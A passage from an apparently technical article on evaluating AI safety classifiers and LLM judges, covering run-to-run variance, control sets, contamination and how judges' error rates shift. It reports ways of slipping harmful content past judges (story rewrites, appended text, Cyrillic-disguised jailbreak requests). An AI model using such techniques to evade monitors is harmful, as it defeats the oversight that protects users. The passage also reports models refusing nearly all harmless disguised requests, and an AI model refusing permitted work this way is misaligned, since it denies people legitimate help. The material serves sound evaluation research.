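For their main result, they generated eight answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and averaged the verdicts. If *p* is the probability that an answer to a given prompt is unsafe, and *K* is the number of answers, the variance of a prompt's average verdict $\bar h$ is

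$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{1}{K}\,\operatorname{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The last term is the noise from generation, which shrinks as *K* grows. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a 15% chance of producing an unsafe answer. With one answer per prompt, this noise gives the overall unsafe rate a standard error of 2.5 points. With eight answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. In practice the noise is smaller, because prompts that always or never produce unsafe answers don't contribute to it.

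The other term, the variation between prompts, stays the same however many answers the models generate. To account for it, Latif and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 200 prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. The difference between GRPO and the original model was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 1.6. The two single runs had given differences of +3.0 and −5.5 points, although the better estimate is close to zero.

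### Measured flip rates

Published flip rates look similar at first but come from quite different tests.

The cleanest test of a hosted service comes from Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. It covers decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Their task here was to pick the better of two chatbot responses. That isn't harm detection, but the score comes from a single pass through the model, as it does for a label-first guard model. Subramanian sent 50 requests to each of five hosted models twice, with caching off:

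| Model | Same decision | Bit-identical probabilities | Mean change in probability | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| DReX-Max | 50 of 50 | 62% | 0.007 | 0.089 |
| Mercury-Decide | 50 of 50 | 28% | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Jev 1.14 | 50 of 50 | 36% | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| d1-ultra | 45 of 47 | 0% | 0.039 | 0.111 |

Jev made the same decision in all 50 comparisons even though only 36% of its probabilities were bit-identical, so a check that compared only decisions would have called it deterministic. Even with no flips, the upper bound on its flip rate is 5.8%. For d1-ultra, which flipped twice in 47 comparisons, the upper bound is about 13%.

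The perfect result for pplx-decider could mean that its server is batch-invariant, or that the server processed both copies of each request in batches of the same shape. Subramanian ran the test on a single day, so it is weak evidence of how the server behaves under other loads.

Subramanian concludes that one run is enough to estimate these models' accuracy, but that results that depend on a probability threshold carry some extra noise. This noise matters more for safety filters, whose operators often choose a threshold other than 0.5 and sometimes set it where many texts' scores fall. A change of 0.07, Jev's largest, could move a text's score from 0.40 to 0.47, past BanglaVeilGuard's research threshold of 0.43.

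An LLM judge that writes its verdict was less stable. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that AI agents can load. Their pipeline used Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 0 to confirm or reject suspected cases. In three runs with the same prompt, 11 of 200 skills (5.5%) got inconsistent labels. That count comes from the paper's appendix, but according to the main text, the three runs covered all 12,847 suspected cases.

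Switching among three wordings of the prompt also changed the label for 18 of the 200 skills. Seven skills were unstable in both tests. If the two kinds of instability were independent, we would expect an overlap of about one skill (200 × 5.5% × 9%). The same borderline skills seem to change labels under any small disturbance, whether from rounding or rephrasing.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, had open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful and harmless requests, always taking the most likely token, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each answer was a refusal. When they reran the whole process, only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, depending on the condition, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. Most changes in wording therefore did not change the verdict. The test can't distinguish flips caused by the new wording from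 flips caused by the judge, which ran on a hosted service.

The flips nearly cancelled out in the paper's main measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Two appendices report different amounts of movement. One gives 0.010 as the largest movement in a repeat, while the other gives a range of 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model. A range over eight runs is normally wider than the difference between two, which may explain part of the discrepancy. It is safer to plan with the larger figure. Flips also don't always cancel out. If four verdicts in 100 flip, the refusal rate could stay the same or move by as much as 0.04.

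The number of runs affects the flip rate as well. Take a text that a judge flags in 10% of runs. Two runs disagree about it with a probability of 18%, three runs with 27%, and ten runs with 65%. A study with more runs will therefore report more unstable items, even if the judge is the same. Converting everything to the average disagreement between two runs makes the studies easier to compare:

| Study | What they repeated | Runs | Average disagreement between two runs |
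|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian | Decisions on the same text, five models | 2 | 0% for four models, 4% for one |
| Latif and colleagues | Grades for the same text | 5 | 0.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, on agent skills | Labels for the same skills | 3 | 3.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | New answers and their grades | 2 or more | 1.0% to 4.3% |

For the agent skills, the conversion is exact. With two possible labels and three runs, the labels for an unstable skill always split two to one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagree. The pairwise disagreement rate is therefore two-thirds of 5.5%, or 3.7%.

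None of these figures can replace a test of one's own classifier, because the rate depends heavily on how many texts are borderline. Code that a scanner has already flagged as suspicious contains more borderline cases than a chatbot's ordinary traffic.

### Deterministic modes

An evaluator who runs the classifier on their own machine can try to remove the variation caused by batching. In vLLM, they set the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1, according to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The same input should then give the same output regardless of batching. The page recommends the mode for debugging, among other uses, because a developer can rule out batching as the cause of a difference between outputs.

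Hardware support depends on the version of vLLM. One version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists a requirement of an NVIDIA card with a compute capability (NVIDIA's number for a chip generation) of at least 9.0, such as the H100 or H200. Another version lowers the requirement to 8.0, which includes the older A100, and adds certain AMD and Intel chips. On the Intel chips, the user also has to select a particular attention kernel. Evaluators should therefore check the page for their installed version and record both the version and the setting.

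Two outside reports show why the mode itself needs testing. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's mode on several small models in their student report, *Batch-invariance*. None was batch-invariant on their machines, and the results varied with the model and the graphics card. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, which the developers had used to demonstrate the mode, so the original claim may still have been correct for that model.

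The other report concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together. One of vLLM's own tests generates text with and without this technique and requires identical output. monishver11 explains in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* that the main model processes four tokens at a time with speculative decoding and one without it, so the shape of the computation changes even though the user sends the same single prompt. With the deterministic mode on, the test passed on other hardware but occasionally failed on NVIDIA's L4 card. The developers considered both a scheduling bug and a failure of batch invariance as possible causes. An evaluator who sees such a failure can check whether it disappears when speculative decoding is off, which only slows generation.

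Testing this mode, or the similar one in SGLang, requires comparing scores across batch sizes twice, once with the mode off and once with it on. If scores change with batch size only when the mode is off, the mode works for those texts on that machine. If they don't change either time, the test was probably too easy, for example because all the texts had the same length. If they still change with the mode on, the setting may never have reached the server, which can happen when someone sets an environment variable in one terminal and starts the server from another.

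### Exact match or reported spread

If the classifier passes these tests, the evaluator can require an exact match in all later checks. When 50 control texts have always returned bit-identical scores, a single changed digit next month means that something in the pipeline has changed. If a classifier's scores vary, the evaluator first has to learn how much variation is normal, and can still miss a small change in the pipeline because its effect falls within that range.

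Exact repeatability doesn't show that a result is typical, though. If the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" are nearly tied, a deterministic engine produces the same label every time, even if an equally valid order of addition would produce the other. The evaluator sees a stable label and no sign that the logits were close. With a deterministic engine, Latif and colleagues would have got the same ranking of their models in every run. It could have been either of their two rankings, and they would have had no sign that it depended on rounding.

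Repeated runs expose this kind of fragility if the evaluator reports more than an average. Evaluators need to report the number of runs along with the range of the totals, because the range tends to widen with more runs. They also need to report the share of items that changed verdict, because a stable total can hide flips. Zhang and colleagues treat their range of 0.01 to 0.06 as a limit on the differences they can detect, and none of their conclusions depends on a smaller one.

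Run-to-run variation is easy to leave out of a reported interval by accident. The main text of the agent-skills study estimates that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable and describes this range as including variation between runs and between prompts, but the calculation in its appendix uses only the uncertainty in the pipeline's sensitivity and specificity. The omission probably matters little here, because the study's worst-case estimate is that unstable labels could shift the 26.1% figure by about 1.4 percentage points. The study recommends that anyone deploying such a pipeline rely mainly on fixed pattern-matching rules, which always give the same result, and use the language model to refine them.

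Taking a majority vote over repeated runs changes what the evaluator measures. Suppose the deployed filter reads each text once and flags a certain kind of text 20% of the time. A majority vote over five runs would flag such a text only about 6% of the time. Averaging the verdicts over the five runs gives the correct rate.

The filter that screens real traffic usually runs on fast kernels in constantly changing batches. Deterministic mode uses different kernels, so an evaluation in that mode measures a slightly different classifier from the one users encounter. If the baseline came from the default mode, switching to deterministic mode can also shift the scores enough to prevent an exact match.

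The evaluator can easily measure this difference by scoring 1,000 texts several times in the deployed setup and once in deterministic mode. If two deployed runs typically differ on 4 verdicts, and the deterministic run differs from each deployed run on about 5, deterministic mode is a fair substitute for the deployed setup. If the deterministic run differs on 30, the mode has changed more than the order of addition, perhaps by switching to another number format, and its scores don't represent the deployed filter.

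For a label-first classifier on one's own hardware, it is usually worth using deterministic mode to find faults in the pipeline and also doing a few runs in the deployed setup to report how much the verdicts vary. With a hosted API, the evaluator can normally only do repeated runs. The evaluator should spread these over several days, since ten runs in one quiet hour may agree with each other without showing how the service behaves under load.

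## Checks against cases whose answer is known

The fourth premise is that the pipeline gives the correct verdict where that verdict is known. Matching old scores is not enough to test this, because a pipeline that always gives the same text the same score also repeats its mistakes. The test also needs texts whose correct verdicts are known.

### Old scores and correct verdicts

A baseline item is a text whose old score the evaluator has recorded. A known case is a text whose correct verdict someone established without the classifier. A text can be both, but many baseline items come from ordinary traffic that nobody labelled.

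In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested four hate speech classifiers on cases with known answers, including 133 sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". In December 2020, the Perspective API wrongly labelled about 128 of them (96%) hateful. Rerunning the same version the next day would probably have reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. The control set that Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for Perspective would reveal a change in the classifier, but not an error present from the start.

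### Positive, negative and borderline controls

Positive controls are clearly harmful texts, and negative controls are clearly harmless ones. A borderline control is close to the line between harmful and harmless, but informed readers still agree on its verdict. The question about killing a frozen computer process is a borderline control on the harmless side. Different faults show up in different controls:

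| Fault | Positive controls | Negative controls | Borderline controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | Fail | Pass | Harmful ones fail |
| Always answers "unsafe" | Pass | Fail | Harmless ones fail |
| Swaps the two labels | Fail | Fail | Most fail |
| Flags every alarming word | Pass | Pass | Harmless ones with such words fail |
| Threshold slightly too high | Pass | Pass | Harmful ones just above the old threshold fail |

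The results for SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service in the same test, were close to those in the first row. It classified 86.6% of the non-hateful texts correctly and made no mistakes in five of their eleven groups, but it caught only 9.0% of the hateful texts. Such a classifier can look accurate on ordinary traffic. In one of the Twitter datasets that Röttger and colleagues used for training, 5% of tweets are hateful, so a classifier that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

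Obvious cases rarely reveal a small threshold shift. If the positive controls score about 0.98 and the negative controls about 0.02, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes none of their verdicts, but a harmful text that scores 0.55 becomes a miss. To detect a lowered threshold, the evaluator needs harmless texts that score just under 0.5. The working classifier's scores can be used to find texts near the threshold, but people still have to decide the correct verdicts. Rounding can also flip the classifier's verdicts on these texts, so it helps to record their scores too.

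### Controls in a clinical laboratory

The US federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require clinical laboratories to run a positive and a negative control for each yes/no test each day they examine patient specimens. A test with graded results needs a negative control and a graded one. A laboratory may report patient results only after the controls meet its criteria, and it must run the controls again after a complete change of reagents or the replacement of a critical part.

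Staff must also handle the controls the same way as patient specimens. For a safety classifier, this means putting the control texts in the same file as the new texts and sending them through the same template, batching and parser. An evaluator who scores the controls separately, one at a time, could miss a fault that only appears in batches.

Some laboratory tests begin by extracting a substance from the specimen, and these tests must include at least one control that can detect extraction errors. The parser that reads an LLM judge's output should also have its own control. The evaluator can give the parser a saved output such as "this is not unsafe" and check that it returns "safe".

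### Pairs that differ by a word

HateCheck contains 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Röttger and colleagues chose the groups by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts and eleven contain non-hateful ones. Each non-hateful text contrasts with a hateful one but differs from it as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" has the counterpart "I love immigrants".

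When a hateful sentence and a non-hateful one both contain the word "immigrants", a classifier that reacts only to that word gets one of them wrong. Perspective caught every direct threat but labelled almost half of the positive statements about protected groups as hateful.

The total score hides this kind of failure, much as F1 did on R-Judge. A classifier that labeled every text "hateful" would get 68.8% of HateCheck right, more than the two language models that Röttger and colleagues trained, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%. Evaluators should therefore report results on positive and negative controls separately.

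The controls also have to be in the language of the new inputs, and translating existing controls doesn't always work. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### A known contrast without labelled answers

Sometimes no labelled texts exist in the relevant language or field. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, faced this problem with Norwegian public services. They built SimpleAudit, a tool that compares the safety of language models, and tested it on pairs of models where they already knew which was safer.

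Each pair consisted of an ordinary chat model and a copy of it with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. Removing that direction leaves the model's abilities largely intact. A scoring method that measures safety should rate the ordinary model higher.

SimpleAudit uses three models. An auditor plays the user in a conversation of several turns, the target responds, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. With *N* scenarios and grades $s_i$, the score is

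$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

If four of eight scenarios get a 4, two get a 2 and two get a 0, the score is 62.5. That looks moderate even though a quarter of the scenarios ended in critical failure, so Gautam and colleagues report the share of critical failures separately.

The test used eight Norwegian scenarios and three sizes of Qwen3.5 as targets, with ten runs for each combination of models. The measure of separation was the AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model outscores a random run of its altered copy. Ten runs of each give 100 pairs. With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, the ordinary model outscored its copy in all 100 pairs at two sizes and in the equivalent of 98 at the third. The lowest AUROC among the four combinations of larger auditors and judges was 0.89.

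They also checked whether the scores depended mainly on the target. Partial η² is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these values don't have to add up to 1). The target mattered most, but replacing the judge would still change the scores, so a baseline from one judge doesn't carry over to another.

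The evidence on repeatability is weaker than it looks. For ordinary models, the score from a single run was on average 8.3 points away from the ten-run mean, while the score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle to within about one point after ten runs. But the nine runs come from the same ten. If *m* is the ten-run mean and *x* is the run left out, the nine-run mean differs from *m* by

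$$\frac{10m - x}{9} - m = \frac{m - x}{9}$$

Whatever the ten numbers are, the deviation with nine different runs is one-ninth of the deviation with one run, so 8.3 points becomes 0.92. The spread of the single runs gives a fairer estimate. If they are roughly normally distributed, an average deviation of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11, so a ten-run mean has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The paper's appendix gives these deviations for single scenarios. For an average over eight scenarios that vary independently, the standard error would be closer to 1.2 points. A second set of ten runs would test this directly.

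A judge can also rank the models correctly but misgrade severe cases. Gautam and colleagues counted how often smaller judges gave a mild grade or a pass to conversations that GPT-5 had rated critical or high in severity. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of these cases, and the two largest local judges in about 10%. GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it regraded the same conversations. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than accuracy, because GPT-5's grades aren't known to be correct.

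The team applied the same tests to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that rates conversations on 38 scales. All 38 were stable by ten runs, but 13 never registered anything, so their scores did not vary. The scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour was active, and its scores depended mainly on the target. Yet its AUROC for the known contrast was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 at the three model sizes (0.5 is chance). An evaluator who checked only repeatability would have accepted it as a safety score. The scale called "concerning" had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination.

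A scoring method that only counts refusals could also pass this test, because the altered models differ from the ordinary ones in how readily they refuse. Such a method would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Zhang and colleagues added the negative controls that catch this problem. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set for testing attacks on chatbots, and its 100 harmless requests on matching themes. They then disguised both sets by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and put each request in a template announcing that it was encoded. The table shows how many of the 100 requests in each set the models refused:

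| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused more of the disguised harmful requests than any other model, but it also refused 99 of the harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user had asked. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests but answered most of the harmless ones. Attack benchmarks usually report only the results for harmful requests, which would make Llama look safest.

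To separate the effect of the template from that of the replaced letters, the researchers also put readable requests into the template that announces an encoding. Llama refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests instead of 10, so the announcement caused most of the increase in its refusals. Qwen refused 12 instead of 11, so the replaced letters caused its increase on the disguised requests.

Looking only at harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared three stages of Tülu's training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99 to 94, a drop that could be due to chance. Refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79 to 48, so the difference between the two grew from 20 to 46 points.

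The result for Llama doesn't apply to every encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests. Refusing disguised text may also be sensible, since few legitimate users send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

The study measured chatbots' refusals, but the design works for a safety classifier too. If a guard model flags 99% of harmful texts containing Cyrillic letters and 99% of harmless ones, it is probably reacting to the alphabet.

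In the same study, negative controls showed that a judge meant to detect successful attacks was faulty. It flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks, though these requests contained no attack. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate, so in practice it was detecting any answer that wasn't a refusal. The researchers discarded all their attack success rates.

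The researchers also tested the judge that detects refusals on a case with a known answer. Chatbots often respond to an encoded request by copying it, so the researchers gave the judge 1,500 responses consisting only of encoded text. It labeled every one a refusal. The fault was in the prompt rather than the model, because the prompt included copied requests in its definition of a refusal. The researchers now recalculate each result without these responses and withhold it if the difference between refusals of harmful and harmless requests changes by more than its margin of error.

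Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made the models look safer. They suspect this happened because a broken test often records no successful attacks, and few people look for a bug when the results look good.

### How many known cases

A fault that affects every text, such as a parser that always returns "safe", shows up in a single positive control. Two controls a day can be enough for a laboratory test, probably because a spoiled reagent affects all the specimens. A fault that affects only some texts takes more controls to find.

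The zero-mismatch bound from the determinism tests, solved for the number of texts, gives the size of the control set. For a 95% chance of including at least one text affected by a fault that touches a share *f* of inputs, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For a fault that affects 5% of inputs this gives 58.4, so 59 randomly chosen cases.

| Share of inputs affected | Random cases needed |
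|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

SimpleAudit's validation used eight scenarios. If a fault affects 5% of texts, a set of eight cases would include no affected text about two-thirds of the time.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the cases at random from the same population as the new inputs. HateCheck doesn't meet this condition, because its authors wrote the texts as tests, and the texts average nine words. If a length limit cuts off the longest 5% of new prompts, all 3,728 HateCheck texts could still pass, and the evaluator wouldn't detect the problem. The texts also aren't independent. The first version had 3,901 texts, of which 3,495 came from 460 templates with different groups or slurs filled in. Texts from one template tend to fail together, so that version behaves more like 866 separate cases.

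A fault doesn't always change the verdict on a text it affects. If it flips only half of those verdicts, the share of visible failures drops to 2.5% and the evaluator needs 119 cases. The evaluator can avoid some of this increase by comparing scores as well as verdicts.

Random sampling is also inefficient for finding faults that affect only harmful texts. Suppose 12.5% of inputs are harmful and a category missing from the template affects 5% of those. The fault then affects only 0.625% of all inputs, so the evaluator needs 478 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. If they sample harmful texts separately, 59 are enough.

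Even a working classifier will fail some controls. At a sensitivity of 80%, it misses about 12 of 59 harmful cases, so those cases can't expose a fault that causes misses. The remaining 47 have only a 91% chance of including an affected text, so the evaluator should start with about 74 harmful cases. Recording which cases fail at the start lets the evaluator identify new failures later. Dropping those cases would leave an easier set that no longer represents the new inputs.

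### Who decides the correct verdict

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the definition of harm. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, so it labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful. A guard model whose policy forbids threats of violence may be right to flag that sentence. An evaluator has to check that the labels on someone else's controls follow the classifier's policy before using them.

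Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label every text. They removed the 22 texts on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other text from the same templates, for a total of 173. They had left out humour from the start because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. These exclusions make the labels reliable but also remove many of the cases on which a classifier is likely to struggle. A high score on the remaining texts is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles jokes.

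Using other language models as annotators is cheaper than using people but less independent, because the models may share blind spots with the judge being checked. Zhang and colleagues checked their refusal judge on 200 responses against models from two other families. Agreement was at least 90% in every group of responses, but one family declined to label 27 of the responses, mostly those to harmful requests. The researchers describe the result as model judgement, not human annotation.

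The most reliable labels follow from how someone constructed the case, because nobody has to judge them. For example, a response that contains only encoded text includes no explanation of why the model won't help, and someone who removes refusal behavior from one of two identical models knows which one they changed.

### When the controls become training data

Developers can train on a public control set, deliberately or by accident, and the classifier may then pass it without having improved in general. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested this by training hate speech classifiers on part of HateCheck. Accuracy rose sharply on the rest, and it also rose on groups of texts they had left out of training, as long as related groups remained. When they left out a whole class of related groups, accuracy did not improve, and the classifiers' F1 on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

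One tweet suggests what went wrong. Its author asked for a scholarship, putting a space after every letter. A classifier gave the correct label, "non-hateful", a probability of 98% before the extra training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck has a group of texts with spaces between the letters, and all of them are hateful. The classifier had probably learned that spaced letters mean hate, a rule that helps on HateCheck but fails elsewhere.

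Evidence of leaks in commercial or widely used classifiers is harder to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a detector of attacks on language models, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, as Zhang and colleagues used them, are plain requests, which a detector of injected instructions need not flag. At least part of the drop could therefore come from a difference in what the detector and the benchmark count as an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guard models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on novel prompts and treats it as a possible sign of contamination, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

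Evaluators can cause a milder version of the problem themselves by choosing a threshold on the same texts they later use as controls. To prevent this, the laboratory rules require that calibration material used as a control come from a different lot than the one used to set the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such separation, since they set all their thresholds on the same 200 requests they report results for.

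Keeping the control set private is the usual protection against leaks into training data, but outsiders then can't check its labels. An evaluator can compromise by writing 200 cases, randomly splitting them in half and publishing only one half. At first, a classifier should do about equally well on both. If a later version gets 95% of the published half right and 75% of the private half, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the published half has probably leaked into its training data. The private half stays private only if the evaluator runs the classifier on their own hardware, because a hosted service receives every text it scores.

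## What a passed check does not show about new inputs

The fifth premise is that the classifier errs on new inputs the same way it does on old ones. This is the weakest premise, because reruns and control texts test the classifier only on inputs the evaluator already has. If the new inputs differ in a way that affects the classifier's errors, the new score can be misleading even when every check passes.

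### Fewer flags, same harm

If a chatbot gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 harmful ones and 900 harmless ones. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 90 of the harmful answers and 45 of the harmless ones, so the flag rate is 13.5%.

The company then releases a new version of the chatbot that gives harmful answers as often as the old one, 10% of the time, but the classifier catches only 60% of them. The classifier flags 60 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones, or 10.5% of all answers. The new version therefore looks safer, even though the classifier misses 40 harmful answers instead of 10.

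A classifier's sensitivity can fall on new inputs even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose it catches 95% of openly harmful answers but only 45% of those that present the harmful content as a story. If stories make up 10% of the harmful answers, its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. If they make up 70%, it is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.60. In both cases, rerunning the classifier on the old answers gives the same scores as before.

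### Correcting the flag rate

An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can work backward from the flag rate to the share of harmful answers. Let *p* be the flag rate, θ the true share of harmful answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Flags come from harmful answers that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

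Subtracting $1-q_0$ from both sides leaves θ times $q_1+q_0-1$ on the right, so

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

For the old chatbot, the formula gives 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%, which is correct. For the new one, the old error rates give 0.055 / 0.85, or 6.5%. The correct sensitivity of 0.60 gives 0.055 / 0.55, which is also 10%. The raw flag rate fell by 22%, but the estimate corrected with the old error rates fell by 35%, so the correction makes the false improvement look bigger.

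When harm is rare, a small change in specificity can shift the estimate as much as a large change in sensitivity. If sensitivity stays at 0.90 but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the classifier flags 16.2% of answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 13.2%. This three-point drop in specificity shifts the estimate about as much as a 30-point drop in sensitivity would, because there are nine harmless answers for every harmful one.

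Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the corrected estimate remains unbiased when the new inputs come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. The algebra supports this if only the share of harmful texts changes, since θ can take any value in the formula, but not if the kind of harmful text changes and sensitivity changes with it, as in the example with the stories. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the necessary condition judge invariance. An evaluator can reuse a judge's error rates for another chatbot only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots' answers.

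The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.85, a one-point error in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 1.2 points. For a judge with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, and the same error shifts the estimate by almost seven points.

### The same answers in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone changes a judge's error rates. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot responses and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. They agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

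Stories had the largest effect on the four judges:

| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

All four ran at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

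WildGuard's overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because it missed more harmful stories but raised fewer false alarms. Its flag rate could still fall by almost a third. If 10% of responses are harmful, the error rates in the table imply that WildGuard flags 20.6% of all responses in the original style and 14.2% as stories. An evaluator who knew only that accuracy had stayed above 90% would have no reason to expect that drop.

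These percentages come from only 50 responses of each kind. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06 for that change, so it may be due to chance. The misses of HarmBench's classifier rose from 6 to 18, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges by adding text to the responses. With some of these additions, WildGuard passed every harmful response, even though it had been the most accurate judge on the originals.

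### The same judge on different systems

A judge can also make different errors on different chatbots. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both. The sensitivities and specificities in the table follow from the other figures:

| | System A | System B |
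|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Expected measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable, although the only difference is in how the judge errs. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite a finding that measured success rates fall as responses get longer. This could plausibly be because judges make different errors on long texts, but longer responses might also actually be harmful less often.

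A classifier's specificity doesn't necessarily transfer to new datasets. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that WildGuard flagged 3.8% of harmless items in WildGuardMix, which WildGuard's developers built, and 12.0% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which another group built. If 10% of the items in PKU-SafeRLHF were harmful, the higher false alarm rate alone would add more than seven percentage points to the flag rate.

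*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for responses to attacks. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four chatbots and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, guessing would be right half the time. For undisguised harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

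These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these responses, or 22%, were harmful (its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The rest were harmless responses that one judge had wrongly flagged, and similar judges may well make the same mistake. Suppose one judge wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless responses, and a second judge wrongly flags 40 of those 50 and no others. The second judge's specificity is 96% on all 1,000 responses but 20% on those 50.

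In the same study, almost all the judges made the same mistake on some requests, which is a reason not to replace human labels with a panel of judges. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

There is less evidence about language. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a test of LLM judges on fact-checking in several languages. The judges had limited accuracy and often gave no answer, especially outside the languages with the most training data. Harm detection is a different task, but missing answers would affect it too. A script that counts them as "safe" would report less harm in the languages the judge handles worst.

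### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates aren't comparable if they measure different things, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require both conceptual coherence, meaning that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate estimates its quantity accurately.

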